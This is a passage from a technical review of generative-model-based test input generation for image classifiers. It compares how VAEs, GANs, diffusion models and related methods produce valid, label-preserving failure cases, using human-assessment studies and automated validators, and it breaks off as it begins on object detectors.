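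Researchers often measure whether a generated image is valid and report that it keeps its label, or the reverse. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists the usual checks of validity: pixel distance from the seed, the Inception Score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and human inspection. The Inception Score and the FID rate how natural a whole set of images looks. In Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, the FID tracked people's ratings of realism across different settings of one generator, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But neither score uses the label that the tester expects, so a set of sharp, varied 9s could score well even if the tester expected 4s.

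### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella had people judge images from five programs that search for misclassified images:

- DeepXplore changes pixels by altering the brightness, covering a small patch or changing random squares.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels.
- SINVAD changes one latent coordinate at a time.
- Feature Perturbations changes the values inside the early layers of a GAN.
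- DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and changes the drawing's control parameters.

The study used MNIST digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs (the SVHN dataset) and ImageNet photographs. For each dataset, the programs started from or requested a single class, which was the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet. Each program produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset. For ImageNet, four programs produced 20 each, and DeepJanus was left out because it had no suitable way to represent the photographs.

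The 220 assessors came from a crowdsourcing platform, and two judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image was not a digit. Riccio and Tonella set aside images that only one of the two assessors considered valid. In the table below, "valid" is a share of the remaining images and "label kept" is a share of the valid ones. The true failures are calculated from the paper's counts.

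| Program | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | MNIST: true failures per 100 images | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | House numbers: true failures per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 56 | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 | 81% | 46% | 28 |
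| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 | 61% | 9% | 4 |

SINVAD's house-number images are the clearest example of valid images that don't keep their label. Human assessors recognised most of them as digits, but usually not as 5s, the seed's label. A tester who trusted that label would have counted 100 errors, while the assessors confirmed about six.

The 50% for DLFuzz is harder to explain, because faint noise should not turn a 5 into another digit. House-number photographs are small and blurred, and some include parts of neighbouring digits. Without a figure for unaltered photographs, it is hard to tell how many of them people would have misread anyway. Poor photographs probably lowered SINVAD's figure as well, but they don't easily explain why it was so much lower than DLFuzz's.

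On ImageNet, between 83% and 100% of the valid images kept their label, but these figures come from only 20 images per program and a single class, pizza. SINVAD's 83% is five images out of six, because the assessors agreed about the validity of only ten of its 20 images and considered six of those valid. The assessors also had an easier task than with digits, since they chose from only four answers: "pizza", the tested model's prediction, another real-world object or no real-world object.

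### Why a latent search loses labels

The decoder of a plain VAE is trained on all ten digits to produce images that resemble the training data, but nothing in the training requires the neighbours of a 5 in the latent space to be 5s. A search that leaves the region of 5s therefore often enters the region of another digit, and the image can remain valid throughout the search. Programs that change pixels directly tend to fail differently. For example, DeepXplore's brightness changes made some images almost entirely white or black, which erased the digit without producing another.

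The search makes the problem worse by keeping only images whose predicted class has changed. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images from 5s, of which 900 are still clear 5s and 100 have become other clear digits. A classifier that is right 99% of the time will misread about nine of the 900 and correctly report a new class for about 99 of the 100. Only about nine of the roughly 108 changed predictions, or 8%, are therefore true failures. If only 1% of the images had lost their label, about half of the changed predictions would be true failures.

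By the same arithmetic, a more accurate classifier has a higher proportion of false alarms among its apparent errors, because it makes fewer real errors and recognises more of the images whose class has really changed. Riccio and Tonella report a related result from their earlier work, in which apparent errors were more likely to be invalid when the tested model was good than when it was poor.

They attribute the invalid images that latent methods generate to gaps in the latent space. They add that Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen during training, while SINVAD doesn't. This difference may explain why people judged all 20 ImageNet images from Feature Perturbations valid. It can't explain the lost labels on MNIST, where Feature Perturbations preserved slightly fewer labels than SINVAD.

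### Automated validators

Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a VAE on the images used to train the tested model. A VAE usually reconstructs images well when they resemble its training data and badly when they don't, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid image. They differ mainly in how they define a poor reconstruction.

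DAIV, from Dola and colleagues, uses a decoder that outputs a mean and a spread for every pixel, then calculates how probable the original image is under these values. To set the threshold, the tester supplies images of the same size from unrelated classes, such as clothes for a digit classifier. DAIV tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one that best separates these images from the classifier's own data, as measured by the F-measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The best threshold scored 0.99 out of 1 for separating digits from clothes and 0.94 for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

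SelfOracle needs no unrelated images. It fits a gamma distribution to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester sets the threshold by choosing what share of ordinary images to reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, or about six of the 60,000 MNIST training images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes SelfOracle's original use as a warning system for self-driving cars, which raises an alarm when the anomaly score of the camera image passes the threshold. An unfamiliar road scene can justify a warning even if people can easily recognise what is in it.

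Averaged with equal weight across the three datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. By the same average, a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, so Riccio and Tonella's own counts don't support their description of the validators as a good match.

DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST digits. Of the 93 images on which both assessors agreed, it accepted all 18 invalid ones and rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones. Many of the valid digits had a background that was no longer perfectly black. People ignored this, but the VAE's training images had no such backgrounds. DeepJanus's house numbers caused a similar problem because they were black-and-white drawings, quite unlike street photographs. The validators rejected all or all but one of them, but people recognised a digit in 46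 of the 76 images on which they agreed.

On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and rejected nothing. Some of SINVAD's images were patchworks of textures and shapes that people could not identify as any object. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns many small features and can combine them to rebuild almost any image, even a meaningless one. For DAIV they used celebrity faces as the unrelated set, but the VAE also reconstructed many of these well, so no threshold separated the faces from the ImageNet images. Dola and colleagues had warned of this problem. For example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

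The choice of generative model also affects which images are judged valid. Dola and colleagues repeated their check with PixelCNN++, a model that computes the probability of an image directly. On MNIST, the VAE had rejected from under 1% to 46% of DLFuzz's images, depending on the classifier. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them, whereas Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed to be valid. The two teams generated their images separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

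A tester can also add the validator's score to the search objective, so that the search looks for errors among images to which the VAE assigns high probability. When Dola and colleagues did this with DeepXplore, it produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. But the same VAE was used to guide the search and to determine which images were valid, so the result shows only that the search can satisfy the validator. The comparison with people shows that satisfying the validator guarantees little. Neither program checks the label, so a 4 that had been changed into a clear 9 would pass even though it was still labelled 4.

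### Images that confuse people

A decoder must learn which features distinguish a 7 from a 9 before it can draw a digit that looks like both. SINVAD's boundary images confuse people, which therefore suggests that its generator has learned something about the classes. But these images often have no single correct label, so they are weak evidence against the tested model.

Such an image can still show that a model is overconfident, for instance if it gives "9" a probability of 99% when people are evenly split. Measuring this takes far more than two viewers per image. Riccio and Tonella excluded 4% of SINVAD's MNIST digits, 26% of its house numbers and half of its ImageNet pictures because the two assessors disagreed about validity. These are probably among the most confusing images, so the published shares of valid images are likely too high. The published share for ImageNet is 60%, but both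 assessors accepted only six of the 20 images, or 30%.

Classifiers and people are not always unsure about the same images. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) describes a search for VAE-generated images of digits and clothes for which a classifier gives two classes similar probabilities. People could easily classify some of these images. The ones people find easy are more useful for testing because the classifier has no good reason to be unsure about them, but they are true failures only if the predicted class is wrong.

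The search found no ambiguous image between the digits 0 and 7, which look very different. It also rarely succeeded with a GAN, whose images are sharper than a VAE's, perhaps partly because the sampling method works poorly with GANs. The classifier was rarely unsure about sharp, realistic images, so some of the ambiguity in VAE images may come from blur rather than from a real resemblance between two classes.

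### Conditional decoders and small steps

A conditional decoder seems to solve the problem, because the tester can hold the label fixed while changing the latent vector. *VCNet* (2022) gives some support for this from an artificial dataset with three classes and eight numbers per example. Encoding an example of one class and decoding it with the label of another produced a result that resembled the requested class, whatever the original class, so the label influenced the result's class more than the latent vector did.

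Valid images are harder to generate, as the low share of valid digits from Byun and colleagues' conditional VAE showed. Weissl and colleagues used a much stronger generator, a diffusion model that takes an ImageNet class as input. Their program, HyNeA, first generates an image of the class. It then uses the tested model's gradients to train a small added network, which adjusts the generation process until the tested model's prediction changes.

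Twenty people judged whether the original class was still present in images from three programs. They said yes in 79% of judgements on HyNeA's images, 46% on GIFTbench's and 29% on Mimicry's. GIFTbench recombines latent vectors of a diffusion model and adds noise to them. Mimicry's low score is not surprising, since it mixes the original latent vector with one from another class. People were unsure in 2.5% of judgements on HyNeA's images and 7.5% of those on the other two programs' images.

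Even the best program therefore failed to keep the label in about a fifth of cases, despite its conditional generator. The exact figures are uncertain because agreement between the participants was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is complete agreement). GIFTbench contributed only four images, from two of the ten classes. The other programs' classes included three kinds of shark, which many people can't distinguish. Participants could also have answered "no" because the picture was distorted, so the study doesn't separate invalid images from valid ones of another class.

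Limiting the search to small latent steps should also help. In the same study, the programs that changed the image least also kept the label most often, which supports this indirectly. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the average similarity between original and final images was 0.74 to 0.78 for HyNeA, 0.35 to 0.57 for GIFTbench and about 0.2 for Mimicry. But the programs use different generators, so the size of the change is only one possible reason why some kept the label more often.

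No single limit on latent distance suits every seed. Suppose a 4 with an almost closed top becomes a 9 at a distance of 0.3, while a 4 with a wide open top becomes a 9 at 2.0. With a limit of 0.5, the first can still lose its label, and the search never reaches most of the region where the second is still a 4. A limit of 0.2 would protect both labels but leave even more of that region untested. To choose a limit, testers need people to look at images from several distances, preferably from seeds near the edge of their class.

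### Labelling by people

If people label every image, the tester doesn't have to assume that altered images keep their labels. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this work by asking people only about uncertain cases. A program compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, including pixel differences and the reconstruction error of a VAE. A small classifier learns from a first batch of human judgements which combinations of these measures indicate a valid change. It then decides the cases it is confident about, passes some of the others to a person, and learns from the answers.

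They tested it on photographs of South Korean power-grid equipment that a diffusion model had altered to show rain, fog or snow. The program reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On altered CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and other objects, reaching the same accuracies required people to label 48.8% and 82.1%. These accuracies count the human-labelled images as correct. When people labelled 82.1% of the images, the program labelled only the remaining 17.9%, and would need about 94% accuracy on those to reach 99% overall.

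With the same amount of labelling, the program was clearly more accurate than a validator based only on the VAE's reconstruction error. Using several measures raised accuracy by 15% on average, and asking people about uncertain cases added another 7.5%. This advantage may not fully carry over to latent searches. Adding fog should not change the structure of the equipment, so a large structural difference is suspicious, but a latent search may legitimately change the shape of a digit.

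People don't always give a clear answer either. Two trained labellers disagreed on about 13% of the power-grid images, and Ghobari and colleagues removed these, which made the remaining task easier. The labellers could recognise distorted images but could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the alteration. Confirming the label in a specialised task like this takes an expert, so company experts had to check every image that the labellers had accepted.

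### Latent regularization

Merabishvili and colleagues tried to prevent bad images by keeping the search near the centre of a GAN's latent space. They used truncation, where w is a latent vector and w̄ the average one:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the vector stays unchanged, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Images near the average tend to be more typical and less varied. For each setting, the researchers used the mixing search to collect 25 images at which the prediction changed. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class. A "yes" means that the image is valid and keeps its label, so the changed prediction is a true failure.

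| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation (ψ = 1) | 11 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Truncation seems to help on MNIST, where the share rose from 44% to 80%. The clothing images had little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the best setting gained only four images, which could easily be chance. The images also became less varied. The average perceptual difference between valid images fell from 0.194 to 0.152 on MNIST and from 0.424 to 0.383 on CIFAR-10 at ψ = 0.6.

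An adaptive version lowers ψ for each seed only as far as needed to get a usable starting image. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds to find 15 true failures, or about 11 seeds per failure, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. However, people accepted only 60% of its images, so it used fewer seeds but produced more false alarms. On CIFAR-10 it did barely better than no truncation.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without mixing, lowering ψ until the prediction changed. Which method found more failures per seed depended on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, truncation alone found 25 true failures from 93 seeds, while the best mixing search found 22 from 169. On CIFAR-10, mixing at ψ = 0.5 found 16 from 118 seeds, while truncation alone found 16 from 266.

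Both methods start only from images that the tested model classifies correctly, and the mixing search also requires the model to be confident. Truncation narrows the test further by favouring typical images, so the test is less likely to find failures that occur only with unusual handwriting or an uncommon view of an object.

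## The choice of generative model

A search can only find errors on images that the decoder can generate. Plain VAEs produce good images of digits and clothes but blurry photographs, so testers have tried several other generators. On photographs, these usually give sharper images and more true failures, but many are slower, and their latent spaces can be harder to search.

### Why VAE images blur

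The images are blurry because the decoder is trained to minimise squared error. Similar images are encoded as overlapping clouds in the latent space, so several images could have produced the same latent vector, but the decoder outputs only one. The output with the lowest average squared error is the average of those images. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a cat's ear is black (0) in half of them and white (1) in the other half, because the position of the edge shifts slightly. An output of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a grey 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. The decoder therefore learns to output grey, which softens the edge.

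The decoder could draw a sharp edge if the latent vector recorded exactly where it was, but the Kullback–Leibler term penalises this precision. For example, a latent coordinate adds about 2.3 to the loss per image if it has a spread of 0.1 for each image and its means vary so that it follows a standard normal distribution overall. If recording a detail in this coordinate reduces the squared error by 2.5, then with the constant s at 1 the reconstruction term falls by 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. This is less than 2.3, so training leaves the detail out. With s at 0.5, the term falls by 5 and training keeps the detail. A smaller s therefore gives sharper images, but it also weakens the pressure on clouds to overlap, so gaps in the latent space can return.

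A cat's outline affects many pixels, so it is worth recording at either setting. Whiskers affect few pixels, and fur varies too irregularly for a few numbers to describe. A test that uses a blurry decoder therefore can't find errors that depend on such details. The tested model may also misclassify many seeds before the search begins, leaving mostly images recognisable from their overall shape. An error on one of these blurred images may disappear on a sharp photograph of the same object.

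### Designing a VAE for testing

Kang and colleagues studied how the design of the VAE affects SINVAD. They varied the number of latent coordinates and the type of network layer, then ran a classifier on the reconstructed images of digits and clothes. Even VAEs with very small latent spaces reproduced typical images, but those with only one or two coordinates reconstructed an unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9. A tester who used that 7 as a seed would be starting from another digit. This matters because a good classifier is most likely to get unusual images wrong.

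With ten or more latent coordinates, accuracy on the reconstructions varied by no more than 10%. It began to fall once there were more coordinates than pixels in the image (784). Fully connected layers, which link every input to every output, did slightly better than convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image. Kang and colleagues suggest that testers may benefit from keeping the latent space small once accuracy has levelled off, because a small space is quicker to search.

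The model's design matters much more for photographs. On ImageNet-32, the ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a classifier lost far more accuracy on reconstructions from a simple VAE than on those from a very deep one. Training the deep model can take up to 99 GB of graphics memory, so Kang and colleagues used one that was already trained.

### Three generators under one search

Most comparisons of generators also change the search method, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in results. Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They tested classifiers on five tasks: MNIST digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

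The search minimises a score, which is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the expected class is 4, an image that gets 0.52 for "4" and 0.45 for "9" scores 0.07. A negative score means the model has misclassified the image. Each round keeps the best 10 of 25 candidates, recombines them and adds random noise, which doubles whenever the best score stops changing. The search clamps latent values to the range observed for the generator. It stops at the first misclassified image, or after 250 rounds.

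Maryam and colleagues started from 100 seeds per generator and task, and ran the search with two sizes of initial noise. They recruited 364 people online to judge the misclassified images, with two people per image. For the larger noise size, the table gives, in order, the number of seeds that the tested model classified correctly, misclassified images, valid images, and valid images that kept their label, which are the true failures.

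| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 99, 73, 36 | 99, 96, 67, 42 | 87, 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 66, 26, 8 | 84, 83, 30, 15 | 95, 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 39, 12, 4 | 69, 69, 22, 5 | 87, 87, 54, 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14, 14, 14, 9 | 85, 85, 71, 23 | 87, 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizza | 25, 25, 20, 15 | 99, 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 73, 63 |

On MNIST, the VAE reconstructed 99 of the 100 test digits well enough for the classifier to recognise them. Starting from each of these, the search found a misclassified image. Both assessors accepted 73 of the 99 images as digits, but only 36 still showed the seed's digit. A tester who assumed that every label was correct would have reported 99 failures, nearly three times the number that people confirmed.

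On CIFAR-10, the VAE lost most of its seeds before the search began, because the classifier, which is about 86% accurate, recognised only 39 of the 100 reconstructed photographs. The search changed the prediction for all 39, people judged 12 of the resulting images valid, and only 4 kept their label. The diffusion model started with 87 usable seeds and ended with 37 true failures, compared with 5 for the GAN. The paper's text gives the advantage over the GAN as up to 32 times, but 37 is only about seven times 5. The 32 appears to be the difference between the two counts.

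These counts are conservative because images on which the assessors disagreed do not count as valid. Some of the VAE's 27 CIFAR-10 images that were not counted as valid may therefore have looked like real objects to one of the two assessors. Riccio and Tonella dropped images with disagreement from their totals, which raises the share of valid images, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

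The diffusion model did worse than the simpler generators on both digit tasks, so a more capable generator is not always the better choice for a test. Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was pretrained on colour images. They suggest that it had trouble adapting to greyscale digits, and that a diffusion model's capabilities are of little use for small, simple images.

The generators differed in their inputs and training as well as in type. The VAE encoded real test images and received no class label, while the GAN and the diffusion model started from random vectors and received the requested class. Stable Diffusion had also been trained on many images outside the task. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on teddy bears and pizzas, whereas the VAE had to represent the whole collection.

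They also lowered the diffusion model's guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, from 3.5 for seeds to 1.4 during the search. This can change an image even if its latent vector stays the same. Some of the changed predictions may therefore come from the weaker guidance rather than the search.

A fast search can be misleading, as the VAE's teddy bears show. Only 14 of 100 reconstructions were usable, but the search needed an average of only 1.36 rounds to make the classifier misclassify them. Maryam and colleagues attribute the speed to the VAE's smooth latent space. It may also be that the classifier already barely recognised the blurred bears, so almost any change was enough.

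The study found no clear evidence, across all the generators, that larger steps made images less valid or less likely to keep their labels. The diffusion model's house numbers were one exception. With the smaller step, 15 of the 26 valid images kept their label, but with the larger step only 4 of 22 did.

### The cost of a true failure

Diffusion models generate images much more slowly than VAEs. For CIFAR-10, Maryam and colleagues measured 2.5 milliseconds per image for the VAE and 1.9 seconds for the diffusion model. Their averages give a rough estimate of search time. At 25 images per round, the diffusion search generated about 350 images per seed, which would take 11 minutes if it generated them one at a time. All 87 seeds would take 16 hours, or about 26 minutes for each of the 37 true failures. The VAE search would take about 12 seconds per true failure, though it found only four.

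Human checking narrows the gap only a little. People had to check about ten of the VAE's misclassified images for each true failure, and just over two of the diffusion model's. At 1.7 seconds per image, which Byun and colleagues measured for digits and clothes, one person would spend about 17 seconds per true failure with the VAE and 4 with the diffusion model. A tester with plenty of real photographs could therefore find CIFAR-10 failures faster with the VAE. But many of those failures would be on blurred images, and even a long search would miss errors that depend on details the VAE's decoder cannot reproduce.

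Training times follow a different order. On ImageNet, the GAN took 15 days to train and the VAE took 42 hours. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took only half an hour because its original developers had already done most of the training. On MNIST, the VAE took six minutes to train, while fine-tuning the diffusion model took almost seven hours.

### Sharper images from a codebook

A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) produces sharper images than an ordinary VAE and generates them faster than a diffusion model. Its encoder usually turns an image into a grid of short vectors, one for each patch. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and the decoder builds the image from these entries. Training keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook entries. Because the loss has no Kullback–Leibler term, the model is less likely to discard small details.

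Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, use a VQ-VAE in a program called ARGUS. ARGUS interpolates between the latent vectors of a seed image and those of an image from another class, replaces the mixed vectors with codebook entries, and decodes them. Duan et al. tested λ, the second image's share of the mixture, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so most of the mixture always came from the seed. During training, one discriminator compared mixed and original latent vectors, and another compared decoded and original images. Both pushed the generator to make the mixtures resemble the originals.

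Ten seed images from each dataset were mixed with 30,000 others. Between 21% and 38% of the resulting images changed the tested model's prediction at λ = 0.1, and between 44% and 63% did at λ = 0.3, depending on the dataset and classifier. The ImageNet images also became much less like their seeds at the larger step, with average structural similarity falling from about 0.89 to 0.58, where 1 means identical.

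Duan and colleagues asked ten people to compare the images generated from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the originals. Even at λ = 0.3, the average rating was above 3 out of 4. But the participants rated how similar and realistic the images were and did not name the class, so we can't tell from these ratings how many of the changed predictions were true failures.

In another experiment, they added 1,000 ARGUS images to the training data and trained the classifiers further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.0% with the images made at λ = 0.3. Adding 1,000 real images from the test set raised it only to 85.7%. This suggests that many of the generated images had useful labels, but a classifier can also improve when some of the added labels are wrong.

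Replacing the VQ-VAE with an ordinary VAE lowered the CIFAR-10 images' similarity to their seeds from 0.82 to 0.66 (at λ = 0.2) and the share of changed predictions from 40% to 32%. The discriminators, as well as the codebook, contributed to the VQ-VAE's better results. When Duan and colleagues kept the VQ-VAE but removed both discriminators, similarity was only 0.70, and the squared pixel error was higher than with the ordinary VAE, which still had its discriminators.

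LATTE, their 2026 program, mixes latent vectors in a similar way but leaves out the discriminators. Duan and colleagues call the images from other classes anchors, because each one sets a direction for moving the seed. They divided the line from seed to anchor into ten steps and chose three steps as the default. Taking more steps changed more predictions, but the gain slowed after three or four, while the images kept moving away from their seeds. The VQ-VAEs matched the training images more closely than an ordinary VAE on both measures they used, and a codebook of 512 entries worked well across the datasets.

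On Fashion-MNIST, two classifiers disagreed about 4,726 of the 10,000 images LATTE generated, compared with 676 of SINVAD's. The classifiers were 93.5% and 92.4% accurate on real test images, so they could disagree on at most about 14% of those. LATTE's images were therefore much harder to classify than real ones, though some may have no single correct label.

A codebook also makes the latent space uneven. For example, a single coordinate might have codebook entries at 0 and 1, a seed at 0.2 and an anchor at 1. At λ = 0.3, the mixture is 0.44. The model rounds both this and the seed to 0, so the image doesn't change. At λ = 0.4, the mixture is 0.52, which rounds to 1. Real images use many codebook entries that switch at different points, so the change is more gradual but still happens in jumps. These jumps make it harder to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. The rounding also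 blocks ordinary gradients, so a gradient search needs a way around it.

### Steering a diffusion model

A tester can use words to steer a diffusion model. LANCE (Prabhu et al., 2023) captions a photograph, uses a language model to change part of the caption, such as the weather or the background, and then edits the photograph to match. The tester knows which change the program requested, but rarely knows what a step in a latent space will change. However, LANCE lacks the advantage of a search because it doesn't use the tested model's responses to choose the edits. The image editor may also change things that the caption doesn't mention.

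HyNeA, the program by Weissl and colleagues, instead uses the tested model's gradients to train its small added network, which starts as a copy of parts of the diffusion model. This control network adds corrections to the original model through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect. The original model stays fixed while HyNeA adjusts the control network to minimise:

pixel distance from the starting image + loss for a chosen wrong class

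The gradients pass back through the tested model and every denoising step. Because HyNeA starts from random noise, it tests the model on variations of a generated image, not of a photograph the tester chose.

On ImageNet, HyNeA changed every prediction to the target class. It ran the tested model 17 to 25 times on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. The time saved was much smaller because each HyNeA run includes a backward pass through the diffusion process. For one classifier, HyNeA took 94 seconds per image and Mimicry took 109. Larger adjustments to the control network shortened the search but visibly damaged the images, while with very small adjustments the search could take up to 20 minutes per image.

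People gave HyNeA's images an average realism score of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. HyNeA also preserved labels best, but its lead over GIFTbench may be smaller than measured. GIFTbench searches the latent vectors of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in much the same way as Maryam and colleagues did. In their benchmark, 109 of 160 misclassified images of teddy bears and pizzas (68%) were valid and kept their label at the larger step, compared with the 46% measured on GIFTbench's four images.

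### Editing the embedding of a foundation model

HyNeA still has to run an optimisation for every image. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids this with a method called DiDAE. DiDAE encodes an image with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many tasks. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image's content. For photographs of faces, Bender and Morik used CLIP, a model trained on images and text. A diffusion decoder then rebuilds the image from the embedding and a noise pattern, which preserves details that the embedding leaves out. DiDAE obtains the noise pattern by running the denoising process in reverse.

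DiDAE edits the embedding along a set of directions, each of which ideally represents one property, such as hair colour. If labels for these properties are available, the method rotates the embedding space to line up with them. Otherwise, it uses the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may mix several properties.

To change a classifier's prediction, DiDAE first approximates the classifier with a linear score w·z, where z is the embedding and the sign of the score gives the class. It then moves z along a direction v until the score has the same size but the opposite sign:

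z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v) v

If z = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0.5), the score is 2.5. Moving along the first coordinate to (−3, 1) or along the second to (2, −9) changes the score to −2.5, but the second move is twice as long because that coordinate has half the weight. Reversing the score along a direction with very little weight requires a very large move, which can push the embedding outside the range the decoder was trained on. Bender and Morik suggest this as one reason for poor results and suspect that the reversed denoising also loses detail.

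The formula needs no gradient search, so DiDAE is fast. On one graphics card, it generated about 12 face images per second, compared with 1.25 for FastDiME, the fastest competing diffusion method, and 0.02 for another method, SCE. Bender and Morik counted a change as successful if it altered the predictions of both the tested model and a second network trained to imitate it. This rules out many pixel attacks that work only on the tested model's exact weights. For a ResNet-18 that classified hair as blond or not, 42% of DiDAE's images succeeded, compared with 92% of SCE's. Multiplying speed by success rate gives DiDAE about 270 times as many successful images per second as SCE.

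However, the second network learned from the tested model and may share its faults. Bender and Morik deliberately trained the ResNet-18 on data in which hair colour was strongly linked to gender. If an edit changes a person's apparent gender but not their hair colour, both networks may change their prediction. That would be a true failure, but if the edit really changed the hair colour, the new prediction would be correct. The success rate counts both cases, so someone still has to look at the images.

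As with Clarity, the linear approximation causes another problem because DiDAE calculates its edits for the approximation rather than for the tested model. The problem disappears when the tested model is a linear classifier on the same embeddings. In that setting, 49% of DiDAE's face images passed the check, compared with at most 11.5% for the other methods.

### Flow matching

Many diffusion methods are slow because they use the classifier to correct the image at every denoising step. Flow matching instead trains a network to move images along a straight path. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from a point on the straight line between a starting point x₀ and an end point x₁. For example, if a pixel is 0.2 at the start and 0.8 at the end, its velocity is 0.6. To generate an image, the program starts at a new x₀ and follows the predicted velocities in small steps.

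*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, LeapFactual, that generates counterfactual images in the latent space of a VAE. LeapFactual encodes an image and follows the flow backwards to noise, using the image's current class. It then follows the flow forwards with the target class, decodes the result and runs the classifier. This usually takes several rounds, and the VAE still limits how much detail the images can have.

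CounterFlow works on pixels and moves an image from one class to another without passing through noise. It uses a VAE only during training, to pair each image with the most similar image of the target class in a small batch. The network receives both classes as input, so one model can handle every pair of classes. A second term in the loss rewards steps that bring the image closer to the target class according to the classifier, and its weight grows towards the end of the path. Sevellec and colleagues report that CounterFlow needs much less computation than GAN and diffusion methods. In the examples they show, digits keep their slant and stroke thickness, while vehicles and animals keep their colour and orientation.

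CounterFlow's images are better suited to explaining a prediction than to finding errors. Its end points are real images that the classifier puts in the target class, so if the classifier is accurate, an image of a 4 should become a convincing 9. To find true failures, a tester could stop partway and look for images that still show a 4 but that the classifier already labels as a 9, though CounterFlow doesn't include such a search. Its training also depends on the tested classifier's predictions, so testing a new classifier would usually require retraining the flow.

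### Searching and grouping in a larger space

The latent spaces of diffusion models are often much larger than those of VAEs. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the MNIST VAE used 400 latent numbers, while Stable Diffusion used 16,384 for every task, about 21 times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit and five times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The diffusion search still needed fewer rounds than the VAE search on both datasets, so a large latent space doesn't necessarily make errors harder to find.

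Counterfactual images from a diffusion model are harder to group than those from a VAE. A VAE tends to place similar images close together because its encoder learns from the images themselves. The starting noise of a diffusion model has no such arrangement. Two random noise vectors with 16,384 coordinates are about √(2 × 16,384) = 181 apart, and nearly all pairs fall between 178 and 184, so the distance between two vectors is a poor guide to whether their images look alike. Grouping is even less direct with HyNeA, which stores the change in the weights of a control network rather than in a latent vector.

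A tester can generate images with one model and compare them with another. LATTE's evaluation does something similar, using a separate image network to measure how far each test image is from its seed. A tester could also use embeddings from such a network to group the tested model's errors on images from a diffusion model. The groups would reflect similarity in the embedding space, which may not match the features that caused the errors.

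Pretrained generators also produce images from outside the task. A VAE trained on the classifier's own training set keeps the test close to that data but inherits its gaps. Kang and colleagues warn that if a face dataset contains few people of a particular ethnicity or gender, the VAE will rarely generate them, which makes errors affecting that group hard to find. A generator trained on a broader collection may produce these faces better. But it may also produce objects, such as pizzas, in styles, lighting or settings that the classifier will never encounter in use, and a real error on such an image may not matter to the people who rely on the classifier.

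## Object detectors and scenes with many objects

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The tester keeps the boxes whose score passes a chosen threshold. In a street scene with 30 objects, the detector can identify 29 correctly and still miss a pedestrian, so the tester has to match the detector's boxes with the real objects before counting errors.

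### How a detector can be wrong

Testers match boxes by their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, labelled "pedestrian", that lies too far to the right:

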